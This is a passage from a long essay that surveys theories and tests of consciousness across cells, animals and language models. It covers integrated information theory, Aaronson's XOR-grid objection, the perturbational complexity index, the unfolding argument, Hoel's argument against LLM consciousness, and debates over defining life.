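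IIT offers a principled answer to the question about the white blood cell that Schwitzgebel's lists left open. A neuron inside the conscious part of the brain has no experience of its own, because the exclusion rule counts its matter only as part of the larger whole. A white blood cell lies outside that whole, so it could have a faint consciousness that the person never notices.

IIT has to explain why removing the human cerebral cortex eliminates consciousness but removing the cerebellum, at the back of the head, hardly affects it. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, and the cortex only about 16 billion. Tononi, whose reply to the 2014 post Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, attributes the difference to wiring. The cerebellum's modules lack sideways connections to one another, so it should integrate little information however many neurons it has.

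IIT researchers have also tried to explain what particular experiences are like. In a grid of units, only groups of neighbours form wholes that a cut would damage, and these groups overlap in the same pattern as the spots a person can pick out in the visual field. Andrew Haun and Tononi (2019) therefore proposed that grid-like areas of cortex give vision its spatial feel. Barrett and colleagues point out that no other major theory of consciousness has an account of this. Haun and Tononi's account depends only on the pattern of connections, so it doesn't require computing Φ.

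### A computer that imitates a brain

Tononi's group reaches a very different conclusion about computers. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed a small network of on-off units and a basic stored-program computer that simulates it exactly. Under IIT, they have different causal structures despite doing the same thing. The network can form an integrated whole, while the computer breaks up into small fragments whatever system it simulates. A new program changes the contents of the computer's memory, but the physical parts still exchange signals through the same narrow channels.

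*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) observes that if this is right, functionalism about consciousness, the view that a system's experience depends only on what it does, is false. A perfect digital simulation of someone's brain would talk about feelings as that person does but have none. Block's unfeeling robot could actually exist, since an ordinary computer running the right program would be one.

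For an LLM, the question is then whether the chips are conscious, not the model. The same LLM would score close to zero on conventional processors but might score much higher on hardware whose physical circuits were densely connected in both directions. Nothing the model wrote would be evidence either way. The theory meets one part of the range requirement unusually well, because the verdict does not depend on how closely the machine resembles a person. However, Findlay and colleagues analysed a toy computer. Nobody can carry out the calculation for a modern graphics processor at every scale, so "close to zero" is an informed guess based on its wiring.

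Under the 2025 revision, settling the matter would still require checking chips at larger scales, even though engineers design them to be as deterministic as possible. Mayner and colleagues argue that a system often has more differentiation at larger scales, where one coarse state can cover many fine ones.

### The conscious grid

Aaronson objects that Φ is enormous in systems that nobody would call conscious. His first example multiplies a list of *n* numbers by a matrix (a table of coefficients) chosen so that every group of outputs depends as much as possible on every group of inputs. CD and DVD players use similar mathematics to correct errors. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible value for the human brain.

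Aaronson used the definition of Φ that he found in the literature at the time. Under that definition, every cut of his original matrix scored equally badly after the correction for size, so the rule for choosing a cut gave no answer. With eight numbers, Φ could have been anything from 2 to 8 units, depending on which cut was chosen. He got a definite answer of 4 by repeating half of the rows, which made the system less integrated.

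The objection also applies to sparsely connected networks. Aaronson argues that a network of simple logic gates, each connected to only a few others, can integrate information nearly as well as a fully connected one. The gates could be XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ.

In the reply that Aaronson quotes, Tononi agrees that such a network is conscious and adds that a plain square grid of XOR gates is enough for consciousness. The grid's Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates. Cutting a grid of a million gates down the middle severs about a thousand connections, while cutting a row of a million gates severs one, so a row has a tiny Φ however long it is.

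Tononi defends his theory by arguing that common sense has been wrong before, for example about whether the Sun goes round the Earth. He thinks a theory should be judged against established facts, such as the difference between cortex and cerebellum. Aaronson replies that if someone invented a thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice, nobody would call it a discovery about heat, because boiling water and ice are part of how we know what "hot" means. He adds that the fact about the cerebellum also rests on common sense. A patient stays conscious after the cerebellum is removed, but that doesn't show that the cerebellum had no consciousness of its own. If Tononi may assume that it had none, Aaronson may assume the same about the grid.

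This is Aaronson's strongest point, and Tononi's other argument does not weaken it.

The other argument is about staring at a blank wall. Even this seemingly empty experience contains countless locations, each to the left or right of others and nearer or farther away. Tononi holds that something physical must account for all these relations, and that a grid has the right structure to do so. Aaronson answers that the fact that seeing a wall feels like something doesn't imply that being a wall does. He also asks why the same argument doesn't apply to a rope, which looks just as orderly.

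In a newer defence, Barrett and colleagues argue that an inactive grid never changes state, so it would have an unchanging experience of empty space, without even time. They conclude that the grid is minimally conscious however high its Φ is. This makes the result less alarming, but it conflicts with the statement by Albantakis and colleagues that Φ is the quantity of consciousness. Part of the defence also fails for a grid that keeps computing. Aaronson had already suggested feeding his system's outputs back in as inputs to keep its state changing.

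Under the 2025 formula, a perfectly deterministic grid has a φₛ of zero, although Mayner and colleagues do not discuss this case. But real gates occasionally fail. If each of a million gates has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, the chance that none fails is about 0.37, and differentiation is about 1.4. That would allow the grid a higher φₛ than any single unit can have, so the revision doesn't resolve Aaronson's objection.

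### What the Cogitate experiment tested

In the Cogitate project, supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory agreed on predictions in advance, and other researchers tested them. According to the workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a large part. The two theories also reach opposing conclusions about consciousness in machines, according to an article in Scientific American.

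The Cogitate Consortium published its results in *Nature* in 2025. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 participants as they looked at faces, objects and letters for different lengths of time. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would hold information about an image for as long as it was visible, and some areas did. They had also predicted that these areas would stay synchronized with one another throughout, but the researchers did not find this. The results also challenged the workspace theory, because the burst of activity it predicted when an image disappeared was mostly missing.

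The missing synchrony counts against IIT, because the theory ties experience to how brain areas are connected. But the prediction also relied on assumptions about which areas matter and how integration would appear in a recording. Nobody calculated Φ, so a supporter can give up one of those assumptions and keep the formula. Finding the synchrony would also have been limited evidence for the theory, since it would have told us little about grids or yeast.

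### The charge of pseudoscience

Early reports of the Cogitate results in 2023 led some journalists to present IIT as a leading, well-tested theory. That September, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They complained that the experiments had not tested the theory's core claims and pointed to its implications for inactive logic gates and very early human fetuses.

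The dispute moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. A group writing as "IIT-Concerned" renewed the charge of pseudoscience in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*. Tononi and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, where they described the dispute as a clash between a paradigm that starts from experience and one that starts from computation. Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth argued for moving beyond the labels "pseudoscience" and "pseudo-consciousness".

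IIT's supporters announced a prediction about synchrony in advance and it failed, so "pseudoscience" seems the wrong word for the theory. The complaint about its core claims is harder to answer. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a weak form of IIT, in which the integration and variety of brain activity help to explain consciousness in particular experiments, from the strong form, in which experience is identical to causal structure everywhere in the universe. The evidence so far fits both. Only the strong form can be used to judge whether cells and computers are conscious. Critics who use the unfolding argument doubt that any experiment could support the strong form, because a network without feedback can in principle produce the same behaviour as one with feedback.

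## Testing a definition of consciousness beyond humans

Researchers usually check a measure of consciousness against what people report. For example, a volunteer presses a button when she sees a face, and a theory does well if it predicts her answer from her brain activity. Because pressing a button causes brain activity of its own, some experimenters watch an involuntary eye movement instead. Kleiner and Hoel (2020) point out in *Falsification and consciousness* that these experimenters must first show, in people who do report, that the movement accompanies the experience.

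Self-reports can't be used to calibrate a definition of consciousness in the cases that people argue about. Cells, flies and many patients with brain injuries give no reports. LLMs give plenty, but they learned how from text that people wrote. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) propose a five-level model for judging AI systems and write that there is no agreed way to measure consciousness even in living things. They try their model on a human and a thermostat. This test could expose a gross error, but it can't show whether the model is right about a fly or an LLM.

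### How people calibrated thermometers

Temperature once posed a similar problem. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, a physicist needs to know its true temperature at each point, which requires a thermometer she already trusts. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how people got around this circularity without first agreeing on what temperature was.

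People first judged temperature by touch, which is good enough to tell boiling water from ice. Liquid in a tube rose in things that felt hot and fell in things that felt cold, so it matched touch in the clear cases, but it was more consistent. If someone warms one hand, chills the other and puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the warmed hand and warm to the chilled one, but the tube gives a single reading. People therefore came to trust the tube over their hands, although they had first accepted it because it matched what they felt. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air.

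Mercury freezes at about −39°C and boils at about 357°C, so measuring more extreme temperatures required other methods. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them, and his scale put the melting point of cast iron near 10,000°C. Others used the expansion of platinum, or the amount of ice that a hot piece of metal could melt. These methods roughly agreed with one another on figures several times lower than Wedgwood's, and his scale fell out of use.

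A science of consciousness could start in the same way, with reports in place of touch, and later trust an instrument over some of the reports. It is less clear that it could extend to cases far from humans, such as bacteria. Researchers can check a platinum thermometer against a mercury one at 200°C before relying on it at 1,000°C, but they have no similar overlap between talking humans and bacteria in which to check a test for consciousness. Agreement among methods also means little unless the methods are independent, and most tests for consciousness are ultimately based on the same human reports. Finally, heat melts iron and boils water whether or not anyone measures it, but nobody has identified an effect that only experience has on the world.

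### A magnetic pulse and a compressed recording

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is probably the closest thing to a thermometer that consciousness research has. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. The idea behind it, which it shares with IIT, is that a conscious brain is both connected and varied. The procedure doesn't compute Φ, and it requires nothing of the patient:

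1. A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex. The researchers repeat this about 150 times.
2. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response for 300 milliseconds (an EEG), and the researchers average the recordings so that unrelated activity cancels out.
3. A computer estimates which patches of cortex responded and when. It writes a 1 for each patch and moment with significant activity and a 0 for the rest, which produces a large grid.
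4. A compression program, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe the grid.
5. The researchers correct that count for the proportion of 1s, because a grid of almost nothing but 0s is easy to compress whatever the brain is doing.

The formula is PCI = C log₂L / (L × H), where C is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H is a number between 0 and 1 that is highest when half the entries are 1s. Suppose a grid has 6,000 entries and the program finds 100 patterns. If half the entries are 1s, H is 1 and PCI is about 0.21. If a tenth are 1s, H is about 0.47 and PCI is about 0.45.

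PCI is low if the response to the pulse stays local, because there is little to describe, or if the whole cortex responds in unison, because one pattern describes it all. One volunteer's PCI was 0.51 awake and 0.21 in deep sleep. A stronger pulse during sleep activated much of the cortex but raised the score only to 0.23.

| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
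| Deep sleep or general anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Moderate sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state (eyes open, no sign of awareness) | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious (occasional purposeful behaviour) | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in (aware, but able to communicate only with the eyes) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

These results come from Casali and colleagues' study of 52 people. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) then measured 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. Some had been dreaming or under ketamine, which can leave a person unresponsive but having vivid experiences, and they reported those experiences afterwards. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error.

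That perfect score slightly overstates PCI's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off to fit those same people. Patients were a fairer test. PCI was above 0.31 in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients, but also in 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state. Those nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, or PCI may have been wrong about them, and researchers can't settle this by asking them.

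Doctors could reduce some of the uncertainty by following such patients over time. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) applied the same cut-off in Moscow and found high values in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative ones. Six months later, one of those four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the fourth's condition was unknown. Two members of the earlier team also worked on this study, so the replication is good but not fully independent.

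### Putting the pulse into a dish or a computer

PCI can be applied fairly easily to other mammals. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that it drops sharply in rats under anaesthesia, as it does in people. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* reports that a variant with a different scale averaged 45.5 in 31 mice when they were awake and 16.5 under anaesthesia. Rats and mice have a cortex and they wake and sleep, so experimenters can at least compare the same animal in different states.

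In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021) grew neurons from rat embryos on a plate of electrodes. One electrode delivered the pulse and the others recorded the response, in place of an EEG. The researchers then added a drug that mimics one of the chemicals that keep a brain awake. The neurons' spontaneous activity became much more complex, but PCI rose only moderately, perhaps because neurons in a dish lack the layered wiring of a cortex. This result helps biologists understand circuits, but it doesn't show whether the cultured neurons felt anything. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) warns that versions of PCI adapted to other kinds of recording cannot be used to infer consciousness directly.

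For a single cell, an experimenter could briefly change the membrane's voltage or add a pulse of a chemical, then record how the cell's molecules respond. Her choice of which molecules to measure, how often and for how long would affect how well the recording compresses. For a chip or a language model, she could alter one stored number and record the changes that follow.

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) reports that in artificial agents, a score modeled on the perturbational complexity index (PCI) fell when information had to pass through a shared workspace, although integration was supposed to raise it. The shared channel made different parts of the agent behave alike, so their activity compressed well, which lowered the score. Disorganized activity in less integrated agents could produce a high score.

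The index could be badly misleading when applied even to ordinary software. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles data so thoroughly that changing one bit of the input flips about half the bits of the output, in no recognizable pattern. A recording of those changes would hardly compress, so the function would score higher than any human. The threshold of 0.31 is meaningful for people because people who scored above and below it could report what they had experienced, but it has no such basis for a chip.

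### Working outward from humans

In 2024 the philosopher Tim Bayne and colleagues proposed a way to extend consciousness tests to new populations. According to a summary in *All animals are conscious in their own way*, they would rate each test by the population it suits, how often it misses conscious subjects or passes unconscious ones, and how reliable those error rates are. Researchers can adapt an accepted test, as Colombi and colleagues did, or derive a new one from a theory. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects to deriving tests from theories because two theories can disagree about whether the same machine is conscious, and choosing between them requires the knowledge that the test was supposed to provide.

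The more promising approach is to treat consciousness as a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not people understand it. Gold is an example. People recognized it by its colour and weight long before chemists found that all gold atoms have 79 protons. Chemists could then say that fool's gold is not gold and that a clear yellowish liquid can contain gold.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea worked out this approach for consciousness in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* (2012). Researchers begin with people who can report their experiences, and list what they can do with a picture they consciously see but not with one that flashes by unnoticed. They then look for a mechanism that explains why these abilities occur together. If they find one, they can look for it in patients, infants and other animals, revising the list of abilities as they go. Shea suspects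 the search will find only the mechanism that makes information available across the brain. Researchers would then have strong evidence, instead of an assumption, that experience and Block's access consciousness always occur together.

For insects, *Insect Consciousness* mentions tests of decision-making, emotion, mental representation and metacognition (judging how sure one is). Such tests are hard to interpret when an animal has only some of the abilities that go together in people. Suppose ten abilities rise and fall together in people, but a monkey has nine, a bee five and a *Stentor* one. The bee might be less conscious than the monkey, conscious in a different way, or not conscious at all and have its five abilities for other reasons. We can't tell which from human data, because the ten abilities never vary separately in people.

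Many tests also can't be carried out on systems very unlike humans, and a missing result is easy to mistake for a negative one. This can happen even with PCI, which is scored as 0 if the pulse produces no measurable response, as it was for 13 of Casarotto and colleagues' 43 vegetative patients. Casali and colleagues warn that a pulse aimed at damaged cortex can give a misleading result, even though another part of the brain might respond normally. A bacterium has no cortex to stimulate, so its PCI is undefined rather than 0. Counting missing results as failures would automatically give the lowest scores to the systems least like humans, but leaving them out may mean judging the bacterium on only one or two signs.

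### Octopuses and noticeboards

Applying a theory of consciousness to non-humans raises what the philosopher Henry Shevlin named the specificity problem in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). Theories of consciousness describe the human brain, and no octopus or computer has exactly that architecture, so whoever applies the theory has to decide how closely a system must match the description to count as conscious.

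A strict version of global neuronal workspace theory requires long-range neurons to broadcast content across the cortex. An octopus has no cortex, so it is unconscious under this definition, no matter how intelligently it behaves. A looser version requires only that many specialized processes share information through a common store. A short program in which three routines read and write one list would then qualify as conscious, and arguably so would an office with a noticeboard. Many versions lie between these two, and the human evidence fits them all equally well because humans satisfy every one.

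*How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* explains that fish can't feel pain if consciousness requires loops between the thalamus and the cortex, but could if local feedback within a sensory area is enough. We could tell which version of the theory is right if we already knew whether fish feel pain, but we were supposed to use the theory to find that out.

Doing without a theory is not obviously better. *Consciousness at sea* argues that if nobody knows what produces consciousness, there is little reason to trust a favoured sign of it, such as an advanced form of associative learning. Shevlin responds by adapting a proposal from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who looks for abilities that conscious perception makes easier in people, without a full theory of why it does. This approach doesn't count a noticeboard as conscious, because a noticeboard has no such abilities.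 It works less well for a machine that acquired the abilities by copying people.

### Discounting what imitation can produce

An indicator is an observable sign of consciousness. The more often conscious systems have it relative to unconscious ones, the more it raises the probability that a system with it is conscious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain animal feels pain. The animal then nurses a wound and gives up food to get a painkiller. If an animal that feels pain would do this 60 per cent of the time and one that doesn't would do it 10 per cent of the time, the probability that this animal feels pain rises to 40 per cent.

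Suppose an LLM, which also starts with a 10 per cent probability of being conscious, writes that it is in pain. Because it learned from human writing, it would probably do so in the right context whether or not it felt anything. If the chance of it writing this is 95 per cent when it is conscious and 90 per cent when it is not, the probability that it is conscious rises only to about 10.5 per cent.

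The discount applies only to things that imitation can explain. It makes an LLM's talk of pain nearly worthless as evidence, but it is not evidence that the LLM feels nothing. It also doesn't affect evidence about how the system works inside, which is one reason organization counts for more than surface behaviour in Chandaria and colleagues' model. For example, some researchers insert a concept into an LLM's internal activity and ask the LLM whether it notices anything odd. Erik Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, describes this as the best evidence for introspection in LLMs, but adds that they detect the concept only some of the time and that a shallow mechanism might explain these detections.

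When a model reproduces some behaviour associated with consciousness, Bridewell and Isaac take this as evidence that the behaviour is not enough for consciousness, and look for something further. This method is sensible if we already know that the model isn't conscious, but it can't test whether the model is conscious, because it assumes that it isn't.

### Different insides, same answers

Some critics think that many theories can't be tested even in principle. In 2007 Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argued that a network of just a few neurons can meet the conditions that most theories set. If consciousness only requires feedback, for instance, two neurons that excite each other are enough. A theorist can reply that such a network is very slightly conscious, or can require a minimum size, but that size needs a justification other than excluding small networks.

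The unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019, challenges IIT and other theories that tie consciousness to causal structure. A unit that flips whenever it receives a 1 can track whether the number of 1s is odd or even. It needs feedback, because its next state depends on its present one. If no more than ten signals will arrive, an engineer can replace it with ten units in a row, each of which combines one signal with the result from the unit before. The row always gives the same answer as the original unit, but information only travels forwards, and IIT assigns a network without feedback a Φ of zero. With enough units, an engineer can unfold much larger networks in the same way. If a network with feedback outputs the report "I see red", its unfolded version does too, so no experiment that relies on reports can show that IIT is right to call one conscious and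 the other not.

Kleiner and Hoel extend the argument to almost every theory. An experiment compares the theory's prediction, based on what goes on inside a system, with the experimenter's inference, based on what the system says or does. If the theory predicts that a woman is seeing a dog and she says "cat", her answer counts against the theory. If the experimenter then replaces her with a system that gives all the same answers but works differently inside, the inference stays the same while the prediction changes. The two no longer match, so the theory is false. A theory can avoid this if its predictions follow the reports exactly, but then prediction and inference can never differ, and no experiment could show the theory wrong. Behaviourism, which counts anything that acts conscious as conscious, has this fault.

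Hoel argues that theories about computation are open to the same substitution if they are tied to a program's steps, because two programs can sort a list into the same order by different steps. Natesh Ganesh (2020) disputes this in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, where he tries to prove that no such substitutes exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. Hoel answers such objections by saying that a theory is unfalsifiable if its predictions change when, and only when, the reports change.

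The more natural reply is to question the substitute's reports. Experimenters believe a woman who says "cat" because she is human like them. If IIT is true, the unfolded network feels nothing and its reports are false, so anyone who uses those reports to refute IIT has already assumed that IIT is wrong. Doerig's group has rejected appeals to first-person experience as a defence of such theories, and Hoel thinks that ignoring the substitutes artificially protects a theory. But scientists can reasonably distrust the substitute's reports, just as they would distrust an instrument whose internal parts they knew had been replaced.

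If reports count only when they come from humans or creatures much like them, as this reply implies, a theory can be tested only on those subjects. IIT's supporters can accept that and go on running experiments like Cogitate, but then the theory's success with people is their only support for claims about whether yeast and computer chips are conscious.

### Hoel's case against conscious language models

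Hoel uses the substitution argument to conclude that no testable theory can count an LLM as conscious if its connections are fixed, as they are when a company releases it, and therefore that such an LLM isn't conscious. A mathematical theorem implies that a network with a single, extremely wide layer can imitate the LLM's answers as closely as one likes, and a lookup table of stored replies, like Blockhead, can imitate that network. Hoel argues that a theory could call the table conscious only on the basis of its answers, and that a theory relying on answers alone is unfalsifiable. If a theory instead calls the LLM conscious because of something the table lacks, such as multiple layers, then replacing the LLM with the table changes the theory's prediction but not the answers, which refutes the theory.

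The last step also assumes, as Hoel acknowledges, that some testable and informative theory of consciousness is true. Without that assumption, he has shown at most that science could never establish that an LLM is conscious. The table is imaginary, since even for short prompts it would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The same argument would seem to prove that people are unconscious. Hoel avoids this conclusion by appealing to continual learning. A table always gives the same reply to the same input, whereas a person changes with every experience, so no fixed table can replace a person. An LLM doesn't change after release. It seems to remember a conversation only because the software feeds the whole text back in each time.

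This is the least convincing part of the argument. What a person says also depends on how she started out and what has happened to her since, so a large enough table of life histories could reproduce what she says. Hoel excludes that table because it takes her history as an input and she doesn't take it as one. The person and the LLM then differ only in where the record of the past is stored, in her synapses or in a text file, and he doesn't explain why experience should depend on that. He suggests that every experience may have to leave a trace in the brain, which researchers could investigate by looking for experiences that leave none.

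Continual learning has the advantage of being a criterion that can be applied to anything. An ordinary thermostat fails it, and so does a released LLM, though Hoel leaves open whether a model might be conscious while its developers are training it. *Stentor*, which habituates to taps, and a thermostat that adapts to a household's habits both meet it. Hoel offers learning only as a necessary condition for consciousness, so he need not say that either of them feels anything.

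## Whether one definition can cover the whole range

None of the definitions so far gives a clear and believable answer for every system from a bacterium to a language model. Perhaps nobody has found the right definition yet, or perhaps requiring one to cover the whole range is too strict. Biologists have had a similar argument about "life". They confidently call dogs and oak trees alive but have never agreed on a definition.

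### Defining water before chemistry

Defining life as anything with a metabolism makes it hard to explain why a fire is not alive. Many researchers on the origin of life define life as a chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, but that definition excludes mules, which are sterile. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining ‘Life’*, expect such counterexamples to continue until biologists have a general theory of living things.

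They compare the situation to defining water before anyone knew about molecules. A seventeenth-century investigator could only list properties, such as being clear, tasteless and good at dissolving things. The alchemists thought dissolving things was the important property, so they called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or "strong water". Studying the concept of water would never have revealed that water is H₂O. A definition works for "bachelor" because people decided what makes someone a bachelor, but what makes something water doesn't depend on human decisions.

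Relying on a premature definition can cause practical trouble. In 1976 one experiment on the Viking landers gave a result on Mars that, according to the head of the biology team, scientists would almost certainly have taken as evidence of life if they had seen no other data. But another instrument detected no organic molecules, and most scientists concluded that there was no life, in effect defining life by its chemistry. Later work suggested that this second instrument would have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil.

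If consciousness is a natural kind, the comparison with water applies, but waiting for a theory is less promising than it was for water. Chemists could collect water from many places and test it. Harnad (2025), in *Pondering “consciousness”*, calls feeling the only thing anyone observes directly, and only the one who feels can observe it. A theory of consciousness therefore has to get most of its support from human cases, however long we wait.

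Intelligence may not be a natural kind. It could be like jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, or it could be a category that people made for their own purposes. Cleland and Chyba accept that if life is not a natural kind, how to define it is only a choice about language. The same would be true of intelligence, and no future discovery would settle its definition.

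Even a mature theory may not provide a perfect definition. In *Why the term ‘life’ is important to research in astrobiology* (2022), Cleland points out that even the purest samples of water contain more than H₂O molecules. Chemists can explain how water behaves without a strict rule for what counts as water, so it would be unreasonable to demand such a rule for intelligence or consciousness.

### Impossible or pointless

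Machery (2012) argues in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* that defining life is impossible if "life" means the everyday concept, and pointless if it means a scientific one.

The case against defining the everyday concept comes from psychology. People classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones, which would be odd if they were checking a list of conditions. They seem to compare a new case with a typical example or with remembered cases, or to look for the category that best explains what they see. No neat definition is likely to reproduce all the resulting judgements. Someone could discard judgements until the rest fitted a definition, but different choices about which to discard would lead to different definitions.

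Scientific definitions of life differ because scientists have different purposes. A chemist can wait to see whether a mixture evolves, but the operator of a Mars lander can't. Researchers on the origin of life want a loose definition that includes things simpler than cells. A programmer who claims to have created life inside a computer needs to meet a strict one, because meeting a loose one would convince nobody. Machery sees no reason to think that any one of these definitions would tell us what life is.

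Much of this applies to intelligence. Chollet wanted to compare AI systems with people, while Levin wanted to understand how bodies regrow, so they measure different things. But a definition can be useful without being the only one. In *Is defining life pointless?*, Bich and Green respond to pessimism about defining life by arguing that working definitions influence what researchers look for and how they evaluate their results. Chollet's definition of intelligence has done this too, leading to games in which researchers could separate a model's ability from the help its software gave it.

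Using a different definition in each field is less satisfactory for consciousness than for intelligence. An anaesthetist and an insect farmer may need different tests, but both want to know whether a creature can feel pain. If their definitions gave different answers for the same fly, at least one would be wrong about whether it can.

### Profiles instead of a single scale

In *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) suggest spending less effort on definitions. In what they call the definition-first approach, researchers propose a mark of cognition, such as having internal representations, and then check which organisms have it. In the evolutionary approach, researchers start with a particular ability, such as memory, and look for related abilities in distant branches of the tree of life. They treat a definition as a starting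 point to revise as they learn more.

Research on how organisms develop is a precedent for making progress without an agreed definition. Biologists still disagree about whether a single-celled organism "develops" at all, but they discovered that very different animals use related genes, called *Hox* genes, to lay out the body from front to back. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had earlier called searching for such shared genes "quite futile" except in close relatives. A strict definition of development might have discouraged that search further.

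Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims also warn against deciding in advance that all organisms have cognition, because asking when cognition began would then be the same as asking when life began. Finding a shared mechanism doesn't settle much either. Bacteria in a biofilm and neurons both signal by letting potassium through channels in their membranes, and both use this in forms of memory, but biologists would still have to explain why the two kinds of memory differ.

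This is a good way to study organisms, but it doesn't meet the range requirement. A language model isn't on the tree of life, so nobody can trace its memory back to a common ancestor with *Stentor*. Researchers also need some idea of what memory is to look for it, so they still need definitions, though only of separate abilities.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch and the comparative psychologists Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed something similar for consciousness in *Dimensions of animal consciousness* (2020). They describe an animal's consciousness by how rich its perceptions are, how rich its good and bad feelings are, how unified its experience is at one moment, how well it connects experiences over time, and how aware it is of itself. An octopus, which has most of its neurons in its arms, might have a rich sense of touch but less unified experience than a jay. A jay that remembers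 what food it hid, and where and when it hid it, might connect experiences over time better than an octopus.

Two animals can still be ranked if one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. But if the octopus leads on two dimensions and the jay on three, the ranking depends on how much weight each dimension gets, and biology doesn't determine that. Any attempt to combine a profile of intelligence into a single score has the same problem.

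A profile of consciousness also assumes that there is some consciousness to describe. A researcher profiling a bacterium would not know whether to enter five zeros or leave the profile blank. Five zeros for intelligence would mean that the bacterium can do very little, but entering five zeros for consciousness would mean deciding without evidence that it is not conscious, which is disputed.

### Can experience be half present?

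Many words have vague boundaries. For example, nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Dupré (2025), who argues that living things are processes, gives the example of a storm, which can be a definite individual although nobody can say exactly where it begins.

Vagueness does little harm to a definition of intelligence, because intelligence comes in degrees. A researcher can report that one system learns twice as efficiently as another without deciding whether either counts as intelligent. Experience also varies in intensity, but even the faintest pain is felt. Many philosophers therefore think experience is either present or absent. Jonathan Simon, for example, has argued that "phenomenally conscious" can't have borderline cases.

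Schwitzgebel disagrees in *Borderline consciousness* (2023). Imagine arranging animals from the simplest to the most complex, with only a tiny difference between neighbours. There seem to be four possibilities:

- Consciousness goes all the way down, perhaps even to things that are not alive.
- It is confined to human beings or to something almost as exclusive.
- It appears suddenly at some point in the line, so that one animal has it and its nearly identical neighbour does not.
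- In some animals it is neither definitely present nor definitely absent.

Of these options, Schwitzgebel finds borderline consciousness the least hard to believe. The usual objection is that nobody can imagine a state that is only partly an experience. He replies that imagining what a state is like means imagining one that is definitely like something, so nobody could imagine a borderline case even if many existed.

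This answers the objection but doesn't explain what a borderline experience would be. A defender of sharp boundaries can also point out that a small change sometimes has a sudden effect, as when a neuron receives just enough stimulation to fire. IIT has a built-in sharp boundary, because under its exclusion rule a unit is either part of a conscious whole or not. Schwitzgebel could reply that even a neuron takes time to fire, so a close enough look would reveal intermediate stages.

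If he is right, a definition that gives a "yes" or "no" for every system is too exact, and the range requirement has to allow "borderline" as an answer. "Borderline" would differ from "unknown". A researcher who gives a fly a 50 per cent chance of being conscious is expressing doubt about a fact. If the fly is a borderline case, there is no such fact, and no better test could bring her estimate closer to 0 or 100. It would also be unclear how much the fly's welfare should count.

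### Neurons that play Pong

The title of a 2022 paper in *Neuron* by Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs claims that neurons in a dish "learn and exhibit sentience". The researchers grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a plate of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of Pong. Some electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the neurons' activity in other regions moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of unpredictable stimulation when it missed. The researchers expected the neurons to reorganize their activity in ways that made the signals more predictable. The cultures, called DishBrain, improved within five minutes of play in a way that the controls did not.

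The paper defined sentience as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. The cultures qualified under that definition, as would a *Stentor* that gets used to taps. In 2023, neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı objected in the same journal that the experiment did not justify talk of sentience or intelligence. Kagan's group replied that they had defined their terms, and called on researchers to agree on a common vocabulary.

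Defining "sentience" protects a paper from the charge of vagueness, but readers may still take the word in its usual sense, the capacity to feel, especially when it appears in the title, as it did here.

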